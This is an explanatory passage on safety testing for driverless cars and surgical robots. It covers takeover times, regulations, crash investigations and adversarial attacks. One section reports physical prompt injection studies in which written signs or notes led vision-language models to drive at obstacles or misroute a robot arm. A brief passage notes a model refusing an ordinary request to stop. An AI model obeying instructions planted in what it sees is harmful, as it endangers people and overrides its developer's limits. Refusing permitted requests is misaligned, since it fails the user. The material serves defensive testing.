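The robot completed all eight procedures without a person steering it, although someone had to change its instruments. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, for example by trying again when it missed its grip on an artery. A robot that could only follow a perfect sequence would be of little use in surgery. But the experiment tested self-correction only on dead organs, which neither bleed nor move with breathing. A failed grip does no harm there, while in a patient it might tear the artery and fill the camera's view with blood.

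It also covered only part of a gallbladder removal. The robot did not have to get into the abdomen, free the duct and artery from inflamed tissue or finish detaching the gallbladder from the liver.

### Live animals since SRT-H

*The Surgeon's Third Hand* (2025), an announcement from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes a robot that used learned automation to perform several surgical tasks in live animals with only visual input. The university calls this the first live-animal test of automation that can do more than one kind of task. Live animals are a more realistic setting than SRT-H's, but separate assisting tasks are easier to supervise than a long sequence in which each step depends on the last. There seems to be no published test yet of SRT-H's full sequence in a live animal or a patient.

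The best-known animal operations of 2026 were not autonomous. In July, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that humanoid robots had helped remove gallbladders from two live pigs. In one operation, a robot worked with a human assistant, and in the other, two robots worked side by side. The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* reports that surgeons controlled every movement from a console, which is Level 0 on the scale by Yang and colleagues.

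Before the live operations, the team tested the robots on a bench and asked people with different amounts of surgical experience to use them on practice tasks. According to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, the team had to recalibrate the robots several times during live surgery, so the operations took much longer than with existing surgical robots. The robots' movements also lagged behind the surgeon's. Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons, expects the operations to get faster, because the first robotic keyhole operation took six hours and the same kind of surgery now takes 30 minutes.

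The main advantage of the humanoid robots is that hospitals in remote places might find them easier to use, since each weighs about 27 kg, compared with roughly 800 kg for a specialised system. Two operations are too few to establish Liu's claim that they are just as precise as specialised robots, because even a robot that failed half the time would have a one in four chance of succeeding twice. The operations also provide no evidence about whether a humanoid robot could perform surgery by itself, which is one of the team's longer-term goals.

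### Why chatbot tests are cheaper

A chatbot tester can send a prompt to the same model that customers will use. Each trial costs very little, and the tester can record a dangerous answer without anyone getting hurt. By contrast, Waymo allows several weeks for collision avoidance tests of a new software version, and every live-animal trial of a surgical robot needs another animal.

Chatbot tests are cheaper, so testers can try far more variations and repeat a test after every fix. They also have less need to check whether a simulator models brakes correctly or whether dead tissue behaves like living tissue. Chatbot tests usually use a stand-in for the user. A model playing a suicidal teenager may write more clearly or give up sooner than a real teenager would, and the test does not show what a real teenager would do after reading the reply.

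This advantage shrinks when a chatbot acts as an agent. Testers cannot safely let it delete a company's real records or send thousands of real emails, so they build imitation accounts and files. They must check that the imitation behaves like the real system, much as Waymo must with its simulated streets.

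## Testing whether a human can take over in time

Surgical robots and most cars with automated features rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Testing the machine alone covers only part of the system, because a warning is useless if the person notices it too late or responds badly. An engineer who rates a fault as easy to control is making an assumption about that person that a trial can check.

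Whether a human can take over safely depends heavily on how long the takeover takes. At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in a ten-second takeover period. A surgical instrument moving at 10 mm per second travels 10 mm if the supervising surgeon takes one second to react and stop it, far enough to go through the bowel wall. If the surgeon first needs two seconds to notice a problem, the instrument travels 30 mm.

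### How long drivers take

Takeover time runs from the car's request until the driver's first deliberate action. Researchers often define that action as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject. In one analysis they cite, of 520 takeover cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Reports from four companies that tested cars on real roads gave an average of only 1.14 seconds, with test drivers whose job was to be ready to step in.

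A few drivers take much longer than average to take over. In one study at 100 km/h, the median time was 3.5 seconds and the slowest driver took 6.7 seconds. The car would travel another 89 metres in the time between the two. A company that planned for the median driver would leave the slowest drivers with too little time.

Drivers also need time after their first action to understand the traffic and steer or brake safely. Researchers most often test a total of 7 seconds, and their recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate that the recommended totals leave drivers about 6 seconds on average after they take over. If the request comes much earlier, a driver who sees no danger may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues would prefer cars to adjust the time to the driver and the situation, but a car would then have to predict how quickly its driver will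 respond.

Drivers take over more slowly when they are holding a phone or looking at something else, according to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies. They respond faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, and faster if they have already taken over once in the same experiment. A trial that averages each person's times over ten takeovers could therefore make drivers look faster than they would be on an ordinary journey, when they may not have taken over for months.

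Another review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covered 51 studies and found that alerts shortened takeover times by about 65%. This is a concern for Level 2 cars, in which the driver often has to notice a mistake without an alert because the software has missed it.

### How attention declines

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars for a month to see how their behaviour changed. In the first study, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that two of the three groups were more likely to be distracted or take both hands off the wheel in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group was inattentive from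 the start. Its members were distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

In the second study, 14 people with no experience of such systems drove a 2020 Tesla with Autopilot. According to Electronics360, they drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel, according to Malay Mail (2024). This normally stopped the warnings from escalating. But a driver can nudge the wheel without looking up, so a company that counted only answered warnings would overestimate how closely people were watching the road.

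Both studies were small and used older cars, so the exact figures may not apply to newer systems that track the driver's eyes. They still show that a one-hour trial is too short, because most of the Volvo drivers became less attentive only after they got used to the system.

### The UN rules on takeover

Two UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) regulations deal with this problem in cars that still need a driver. Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, and Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane.

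| | Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Regulation 157 (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's job | Watch the road all the time | Be ready to take over when asked |
| What the car monitors | Hands on the wheel and direction of gaze | Signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate movement |
| When the car makes a request | At the latest after 5 seconds of looking away | When it is reaching its limits or the driver seems unavailable |
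| If the driver does not respond | It starts a safe stop, at most 18 seconds after the driver looked away | It starts to stop by itself, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request |

The 18 seconds is the sum of the longest delays that UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) allows. The car must ask the driver to look at the road within 5 seconds, strengthen the warning within another 3, and begin stopping within another 10. At 60 km/h it could travel 300 metres in those 18 seconds. The car must also ask the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds with no hands on it, but it can wait another 5 if it detects that the driver is watching the road.

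UNECE acknowledges that driver-monitoring systems pick up physical signs of inattention but cannot directly detect whether the driver is thinking about something else. It also warns that people supervise a driving system less as it improves, because they come to trust it. Improving the software could therefore make the driver a less reliable backup.

Regulation 157 originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h, at which a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. The system must keep driving during those ten seconds and brake for sudden dangers by itself, although a severe fault may force it to start stopping earlier. The rules published by UNECE require the system to switch off any film the driver is watching on the car's own screen as soon as it asks the driver to take over, but it cannot switch off a phone in the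 driver's hand.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, gives this sequence in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

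| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg, but it never recognises her as a pedestrian or predicts her path |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

By the time the software determined that a crash was imminent, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had designed the car not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator to brake instead. She had been looking down at her phone, and SiliconANGLE (2019) reports that she spent 34% of the trip glancing at it.

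An alert operator would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid Herzberg, according to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*. The car had been travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared needs about 2.8 seconds' warning to stop from that speed. An alert operator might therefore have stopped in time, and even late braking would have made the impact less severe.

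The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. The car had a camera pointing at the operator, so Uber could have measured how often its operators looked away before it relied on them to brake. The NTSB recommended that companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and that regulators check whether the companies' plans include adequate monitoring of operators.

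### Investigations into Tesla's supervised software

Tesla sells its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software to ordinary drivers, who have to supervise it without a test operator's training. *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (Condon, 2026) described three open federal investigations into the software in early September 2026. Two are partly about whether drivers had enough time to step in.

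The first investigation concerns glare, fog and other conditions that reduce visibility for the car's cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage, which covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

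The second investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Some cars stopped at a red light and then drove through it. A driver who has just watched the car stop correctly has little reason to expect this, so NHTSA is examining whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond.

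The third investigation is about late crash reports. Investigators need crash reports to find such patterns. NHTSA also said that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes in poor visibility.

Individual crashes are harder to interpret. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating a crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, July 2026) describes a case in which the human had taken control. A startled driver may press the wrong pedal, so trials should count harmful interventions as well as late ones. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identifies further deaths in federal filings.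 A system may have been switched on without causing the crash, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it did because regulators redact the records.

### Remote assistants

A driverless taxi still controls its own driving when it requests advice from a remote assistant, so a slow answer usually leaves it waiting instead of causing a crash. A wrong answer can be more dangerous. In January 2024, a remote assistant mistakenly told a Waymo in San Francisco to go through a red light, and a moped rider fell while reacting to the car.

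A company can test its assistants by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their ordinary work, so that they don't know which requests are tests. It should measure how often they are wrong and how long they take, including when the picture is blurred or delayed. It should also send wrong answers to a car in simulation. If the assistant says the road is clear but the car's sensors detect a pedestrian, the car should stay where it is.

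Tests also need to cover busy periods. Suppose 40 assistants each need 15 seconds to answer a request. They can answer 160 requests a minute, so if 1,000 cars ask for help at once, the last one waits more than six minutes. Waymo had a similar backlog in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. So many of its cars asked for confirmation at the dark junctions that responses were delayed, which added to the congestion.

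### Usability trials for surgical robots

Manufacturers following IEC 62366-1 finish with a user trial called a summative evaluation. It focuses on critical tasks, those in which a mistake could seriously harm someone. The standard does not set a number of participants, but the FDA recommends at least 15 from each distinct user group.

For the bowel-stitching robot described earlier, the company might recruit 15 surgeons and 15 theatre nurses who had no part in designing it. They would receive the same training as customers, then return after enough time had passed for them to forget some of it. In a mock operating theatre, each surgeon would start the robot on artificial bowel. After 20 good stitches, the needle would move toward a blood vessel, or the video would freeze.

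The testers would not warn or help the surgeon. They would record whether the surgeon noticed, how long it took, which control the surgeon used and where the needle stopped. Afterwards they would ask the surgeon about mistakes and near misses. If three surgeons pressed the wrong pedal because two pedals felt the same, the company should change the pedals and repeat that part of the trial.

These trials are good at finding common design faults, but they are too small to measure rare mistakes. A problem that affects 10% of surgeons has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 participants, while one that affects 1% has only a 14% chance. Even if all 15 stop the needle in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% (the 95% upper confidence limit). Surgeons in a trial may also be more alert than usual because they suspect something will go wrong.

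Much less is known about how surgeons supervise an autonomous step in real operations. There seems to be no surgical data comparable to the hundreds of measured takeovers in cars. Surgeons do need to be able to finish the work themselves. In a German trial of hip replacements published in 2003, they had to complete 13 of 74 operations by hand after ROBODOC, the forerunner of TSolution One, failed. The trial did not measure how quickly surgeons noticed a wrong cut. Taking over is also relatively easy in bone surgery, because bone stays still and the surgeon can usually stop to think. A surgeon who takes over halfway through a stitch in bleeding bowel has less time, and may be out of practice if the robot normally does the stitching.

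### Chatbot users as a safeguard

Chatbot tests usually treat the user as a reader or an attacker. Developers also rely on users as a safeguard when they tell users to check important answers, but they seldom measure how well users do this.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to about 46% among the most experienced. Expertise helped, but even the most experienced radiologists did not reliably catch the wrong suggestions.

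Bean and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots helped 1,298 members of the British public work out what was wrong in written medical cases. The chatbots identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full description, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%. Some users left out important details, and others did not follow correct suggestions. A developer who tested only the chatbots would have missed this gap, though its size may differ with newer models.

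The same method would suit agents that ask for permission before they delete files or send money. Testers could put one harmful request among 50 harmless ones and count how many users approve it. If most users are clicking "yes" automatically by the time they reach the harmful request, asking for permission provides little protection.

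## Where adversarial testing fits

Most of the tests described so far assume that everybody means well. In adversarial testing, people or programs try to make the machine fail. Engineers use the term for three activities with different purposes.

| Activity | Source of the trouble | What it contributes to an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | An attacker, such as someone who alters a road sign or breaks into a hospital's network | Finds ways to attack the machine and checks the defences |
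| Hard-case search | A program that looks for the worst combinations of ordinary traffic, weather and sensor errors | Finds triggering conditions and helps estimate how often they cause failures |
| Model red-teaming | A user or tester who tries to talk a model into breaking its rules | Checks whether a language model inside the machine respects its limits |

### Threat models and security rules

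The result of a security test depends on its threat model, the assumptions about the attacker. A car that withstands an attack on its camera by a teenager with a printer may still fail when a criminal group with a copy of the car's software attacks the same camera.

The main security standard for road vehicles is ISO/SAE 21434, which UL's *Safe and Secure Autonomy* describes as a framework for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. Engineers list what attackers might want to control, such as the brakes, and trace how they could reach it. They then rate how bad the result would be and how feasible the attack is, for example by considering the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it requires.

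Rating the feasibility of an attack is different from rating exposure under ISO 26262. A car's exposure to heavy traffic does not depend on whether its brakes are faulty, but an attacker can choose when and where a weakness will do the most harm.

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 is binding in countries that apply it. A manufacturer must show an approval authority that it has a system for managing cybersecurity, and then that each vehicle type has suitable protection. It must also test its defences and keep watching for new attacks after the cars go on sale. In the EU, the regulation has covered all new cars since July 2024, whether or not they can drive themselves. The United States requires no equivalent approval, and NHTSA's cybersecurity advice for carmakers is voluntary.

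American law is stricter about medical devices. In December 2022, Congress added section 524B to the federal law on medical devices. It applies to "cyber devices", which the statute, as reprinted on CustomsMobile, defines as devices that contain software, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Most new surgical robots probably qualify.

The manufacturer must have a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after release. According to the text on GovInfo, the US government's document service, the manufacturer must also provide regular security updates and fix critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible. It must give the FDA a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones. If someone discovers a flaw in a widely used video library, the list helps a hospital find out whether its robots use that library.

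The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) sets out the evidence the agency expects. It recommends threat modelling and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the device. The guidance is not binding, although section 524B is. The FDA issued this version on 3 February to replace one from June 2025, and RAPS reports that some of the revisions were made to match new federal rules on manufacturers' quality systems.

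### Altered road signs

In the best-known attack on a car's camera, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues altered a real stop sign using only black and white stickers. Their sign-recognition software misread the sign in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

That software was a classifier, which names the sign in a picture. A car needs a detector, which also has to find the sign in a street scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a finding, published in reply to Eykholt's work, that the altered signs did not fool the best detectors of the time. Other researchers then developed stickers that did fool detectors, but tested them mostly on academic software.

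Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published methods of hiding signs from detectors and tested them on four popular commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. They assumed that an attacker cannot see the car's software and so designs stickers using a public detector, hoping the stickers will also fool the car. The researchers drove past stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park. They made three runs for each combination of car, sign, method and public detector.

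The attack worked in only two of the 30 combinations. Both involved the same car model, and the attack hid the stop sign from it on every run. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

This seems to be partly because many cars keep a detected sign in memory after it disappears. Wang and colleagues placed a sign in view of each car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four models still had the sign in memory.

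An attacker who wants to hide a sign from a car that remembers signs has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the stickers have an independent 90% chance of working at each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Memory makes a fake sign more likely to work, because the car needs to recognise it only once. A fake with an independent 10% chance of working at each of ten moments has about a 65% chance of fooling the car overall.

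Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier attacks with this in mind. Some of the originally reported rates were about 50% to 90%, but the recalculated rates were 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full access to the detector.

These results are good evidence that the published attacks do not work on most cars, but weaker evidence about any one combination. If an attack fails three times out of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% (the 95% upper limit). An attacker who could practise on the actual car might do better. Wang and colleagues recorded which signs the cars displayed to their drivers, so the test does not show how a driverless car would respond.

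### False lidar signals

Most driverless taxis also use lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. An attacker can shine another laser at the sensor to make it detect nonexistent objects or miss real ones. Until recently, researchers had shown this only with vehicles that were stationary or moving at no more than about 5 km/h.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a car driving at 60 km/h, starting from about 110 metres away. They hid an object with at least 96% success until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance. In a separate test, they attacked a car controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, and it crashed into a dummy parked car.

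Some newer lidars can recognise their own pulses, which helps them reject signals from other lasers. An earlier attack had little effect on these sensors, so Sato and colleagues designed a more effective one. It removed at least 96% of the lidar's measurements within the area under attack. A manufacturer that had tested its lidar against only the earlier attack would have overestimated how well the sensor was protected.

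Far fewer people could carry out this attack than could put a sticker on a sign. For the experiment, the researchers built equipment that could track a moving sensor, and they assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height.

Defences are improving too. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false lidar signals to make a vehicle misjudge its position. They could detect the attack with the vehicle's motion sensors, which the false signals do not affect. *ATLAS* (2026) provides a shared test set of simulated lidar attacks, with more than 460,000 scans from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. Researchers can use it to compare defences without building a laser.

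Fooling a sensor may have no effect on the car. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and other robots, and traces what else would have to go wrong before anyone got hurt. A phantom car that appears in one lidar scan may disappear when the software combines lidar and camera data. Other errors grow as the software processes them. Creating a phantom just in front of the bumper is difficult, but a moving phantom farther away can make the software predict a collision and brake hard. A security test should therefore run the whole driving system and record whether the car crashes, leaves its lane or brakes dangerously.

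### Signs that give orders to a robot

Zhang and colleagues did not cover vehicles that use large general-purpose models to make driving decisions. Many of these models can read text in camera images, so an attacker can write instructions on a sign. This is a physical form of the prompt injection attacks used against chatbot agents.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested a sign-based attack on a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked by another vehicle, so the correct decision was to stop. The attacker in their threat model can put up a sign but cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software. The attacker also knows the vehicle's task and the developer's instructions to the model, and can query the model beforehand. A program used those queries to choose the sign's wording and appearance.

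The researchers tested two vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. The table shows how often each model's output was to drive forward anyway.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.28% | 87.76% | 92.50% |
| InternVL | 17.40% | 54.29% | 42.14% |

In one case, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and a possible collision but still interpreted the sign as meaning that it was safe to proceed. A car that drove at an obstacle in 17% of cases, the rate without a sign, would be unfit for release even if nobody ever attacked it.

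Neither model had special training for driving, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current commercial cars. But they show that a model can describe a danger correctly and still choose the dangerous action. An assessor therefore has to check the commands the model sends to the vehicle rather than rely on its explanation.

Robot arms have the same weakness. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) asked three models to plan how an arm should sort plastic fruit and vegetables into baskets. They placed one of 20 misleading notes on the table, or a harmless one as a control. The misleading notes produced the attacker's intended result in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

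The study had 5,670 trials, but most were near-repeats, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each model saw 20 misleading notes in three table layouts with three versions of the command, which makes 180 different situations. The researchers repeated each one ten times, with settings that make a model answer nearly the same way every time. They also showed the models photographs, so the arm never moved.

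Some studies simplify the attack further. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) added hostile text directly to the robot's description of its surroundings instead of showing it a sign. The paper reports its success rates as an upper bound, because a real robot would sometimes misread the text.

Samarakoon and colleagues found that simple defences helped a lot, such as telling the model to ignore written instructions in the scene or covering the text before the model sees the image. However, these defences could stop a robot from reading labels it needs. The problem is harder for a car, which has to obey real road signs and, as Burbano and colleagues point out, may also have to understand a handwritten sign held up by a road worker.

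Vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into movements, are also vulnerable. *ReasonBreak* (2026) describes attacks on driving models of this type that write out their reasoning before they act. Small changes to the models' text input made the planned path worse and led to more dangerous failures. Cleaning up the text first prevented many of these failures, but would not stop an attacker who adapted to the defence or altered the camera images.

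### Attacks on surgical robots

When a surgeon operates from another building or city, the commands and the video travel over a network. In 2015, Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington attacked the connection to Raven II, a research robot, while volunteers used it to move small blocks. The robot did not check who had sent each command. The researchers could delay or change the volunteers' commands, take control of the robot and trigger its emergency stop repeatedly. An attacker could use this safety feature to prevent a surgeon from finishing an operation.

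Robots that use learned software to perform part of an operation can be attacked through the video as well. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 620 trials with a research version of the da Vinci. The robot had to either remove a piece of foam, which stood in for dead tissue, from artificial tissue or push a needle through an artificial wound. The researchers tested three types of learned control software, including the vision-language-action model π0.

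The attacks altered the video slightly before it reached the software and reduced the success rate by an average of 61 percentage points. Random changes to the image had little effect, so ordinary camera noise would probably not have revealed the weakness, even if a hospital had tested the robot in thousands of normal operations.

Jin and colleagues compared three attacks. One added the same faint pattern to every image, another calculated a new pattern for each image, and the third imitated a change in lighting. These are the results for foam removal, where one type of software succeeded in nine out of ten trials without an attack:

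| Attack | Successes in 10 trials | With image compression as a defence | Average time before an observer noticed | Average distance off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 6 | 8 | 6.3 s | 11.7 mm |
| New pattern for each image | 0 | 3 | 1.8 s | 12.1 mm |
| Imitation lighting change | 0 | 0 | 5.2 s | 43.4 mm |

The last two columns come from an informal test in which nine students watched recordings and pressed a key when something looked wrong. Surgeons might notice sooner, or later if they were also busy with the patient. But even the fastest average, 1.8 seconds, leaves time for an instrument to damage tissue, so a company could not assume that a supervising surgeon would stop such an attack in time.

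Jin and colleagues also tried training the software on attacked images. After this training, it succeeded in only three of ten trials without an attack, down from nine. A hospital that installed it would make ordinary operations more likely to fail in exchange for limited protection against attacks, which are rare.

The attack is demanding because it requires access to the video stream and to details of the software, including the numerical values it learned in training. Researchers increasingly publish such details, but a commercial manufacturer may not. Secrecy would help but would not be a complete defence, because attacks designed for one type of software sometimes worked on another. An obvious precaution is to encrypt the video and check it for tampering, which doesn't require the software to recognise a manipulated image.

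### Searching for the hardest ordinary situations

Engineers can search for hard cases without assuming an attacker. In a simulation, they let a program control conditions that vary naturally, such as pedestrian movement and the size of sensor errors. The program then looks for a combination that makes the car crash.

If that were its only aim, it might make a pedestrian sprint sideways into the car at an impossible speed. Adaptive stress testing avoids this by penalising unlikely events. In Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, a simulated car approaches a pedestrian crossing while the program controls the pedestrians and the errors in the car's sensors. The scoring works like this:

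- The program gets no penalty at the end of a run if the car hits a pedestrian.
- If there is no collision, it loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
- At every step, it loses a few points for behaviour that differs from what the engineers expect, with larger penalties for stranger behaviour.

The distance penalty shows the program when it is getting close to a collision, and the penalty at each step makes it favor plausible ones. After many runs, it should find the most likely way for the car to crash under the engineers' model of pedestrians and sensors.

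The car in this experiment ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, and the program exploited this to find collisions. Koren and colleagues had deliberately used an unsafe car to show that the method works, so the result is not evidence about commercial vehicles. In their comparison of two search methods, deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from its scores, found crashes that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and it needed fewer simulation steps.

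*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the use of this method on a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them how to avoid it. The search found several types of near-collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. They also compared ACAS X with the system it was meant to replace, and their results became part of the case for certifying the new system.

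For a driverless car, adversarial search is most useful for finding triggering conditions, as ISO 21448 calls for. Engineers can fix each problem and search again. But the search can return many versions of one crash and miss a different kind. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such methods usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. Finding no crashes is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the number of crashes found can't be used as a crash rate.

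### Turning failures into a rate

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate situations as often as they occur on real roads and count the failures. This takes too long when failures are rare. If the true failure probability is *p* and engineers want a typical error of no more than a fraction *e* of that value, they need roughly this many runs:

*N* = 1 / (*p* × *e*²)

*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the example of an event that happens once in 1,000 runs. Measuring its rate to within 1% takes about 10 million runs. Measuring the rate of a failure that happens twice in 10 million encounters would take about 500 million encounters, even to within 10%.

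Importance sampling reduces this number. Engineers make dangerous situations much more common in the simulation than they are on the road, then correct for having done so. Each failure gets a weight:

weight = probability of the situation on the road / probability of the situation in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all the failures, divided by the total number of runs.

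Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing in 10,000 simulated runs and fails in 200 of them. The raw failure rate is 2%, which sounds terrible. But the engineers had filled the test with low sun, wet roads and people running, and the failures have an average weight of 1/100,000. In other words, these situations are on average 100,000 times rarer on the road than in the test. The estimate is:

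200/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 2/10,000,000

The car should therefore fail in about 2 of every 10 million real encounters. If a fleet handled a million crossings a day, it would fail about once every five days. Engineers would still need to estimate how many of those failures would injure someone.

The average weight can hide how much the estimate depends on a few runs. Suppose 199 of the 200 failures were a million times rarer on the road than in the test, and the last was only about 555 times rarer. The average would still be about 1/100,000, but that one run would account for 90% of the estimate. If the random draw had missed it, the estimated failure rate would have been ten times lower. Engineers should therefore check how the weights are spread and do more runs if a few dominate.

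*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to a complete driving system on a simulated motorway, with the other drivers modelled on recordings of American traffic. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling and ranked them by how likely they were on the road, so engineers could see which to fix first.

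The estimate depends on that traffic model. If people run across the road ten times as often as the model assumes, the true failure rate from running pedestrians is ten times the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is meaningful only if engineers can estimate how road conditions and other drivers vary. The estimate also omits any type of failure that never appears in the test, however common it is on the road.

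Long simulations are difficult too, because a crash may depend on a sequence of hundreds of small events. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) let the program adjust which events it makes more likely as the situation develops. On four test systems, this estimated failure probability more accurately than the methods they compared it with. The approach still needs a good model of normal conditions.

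### Red-teaming a model inside a machine

Testers can also use chatbot red-teaming methods on a car or surgical robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might claim a medical emergency and ask the car to drive through a red light. A surgeon might tell the robot to continue after it has reached a force limit. These tests show whether the model stays within its developer's limits when a user asks it to exceed them.

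According to Feakins and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, the document on machine learning in road vehicles, lists adversarial testing as one method for checking "value alignment", which means that an AI system behaves in line with human values and intentions. Other methods include robustness testing and writing down the values the system should follow. Feakins and colleagues add that the document covers the subject in only a few short sections, so a carmaker has to work out most of the details itself.

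Testers should judge the machine's movements as well as the model's reply. If the model agrees to drive through a red light but a separate program keeps the brakes on, the car passes even though the model failed. A model's refusal can also make the car fail, as when a language model in the Talk2Drive study refused an ordinary request to stop.

Red-teaming would help engineers write better rules and find where the car needs a separate safeguard, but it would not test whether the car can see a cyclist in low sun.

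### When an attack success rate becomes a risk

As with chatbots, an attack success rate is not a measure of risk. To estimate how often an attack will hurt people, an assessor needs two more numbers:

rate of injury = how often the attack occurs × how often it succeeds × how often a success injures someone

The same formula works for natural conditions such as glare. Suppose engineers compare an altered stop sign with low sun behind a real one, using these invented figures:

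| Situation | How often a car meets it at a stop sign | How often the car then fails to stop | Failures per billion stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign | 1 in 100 million | 90% | 9 |
| Low sun | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

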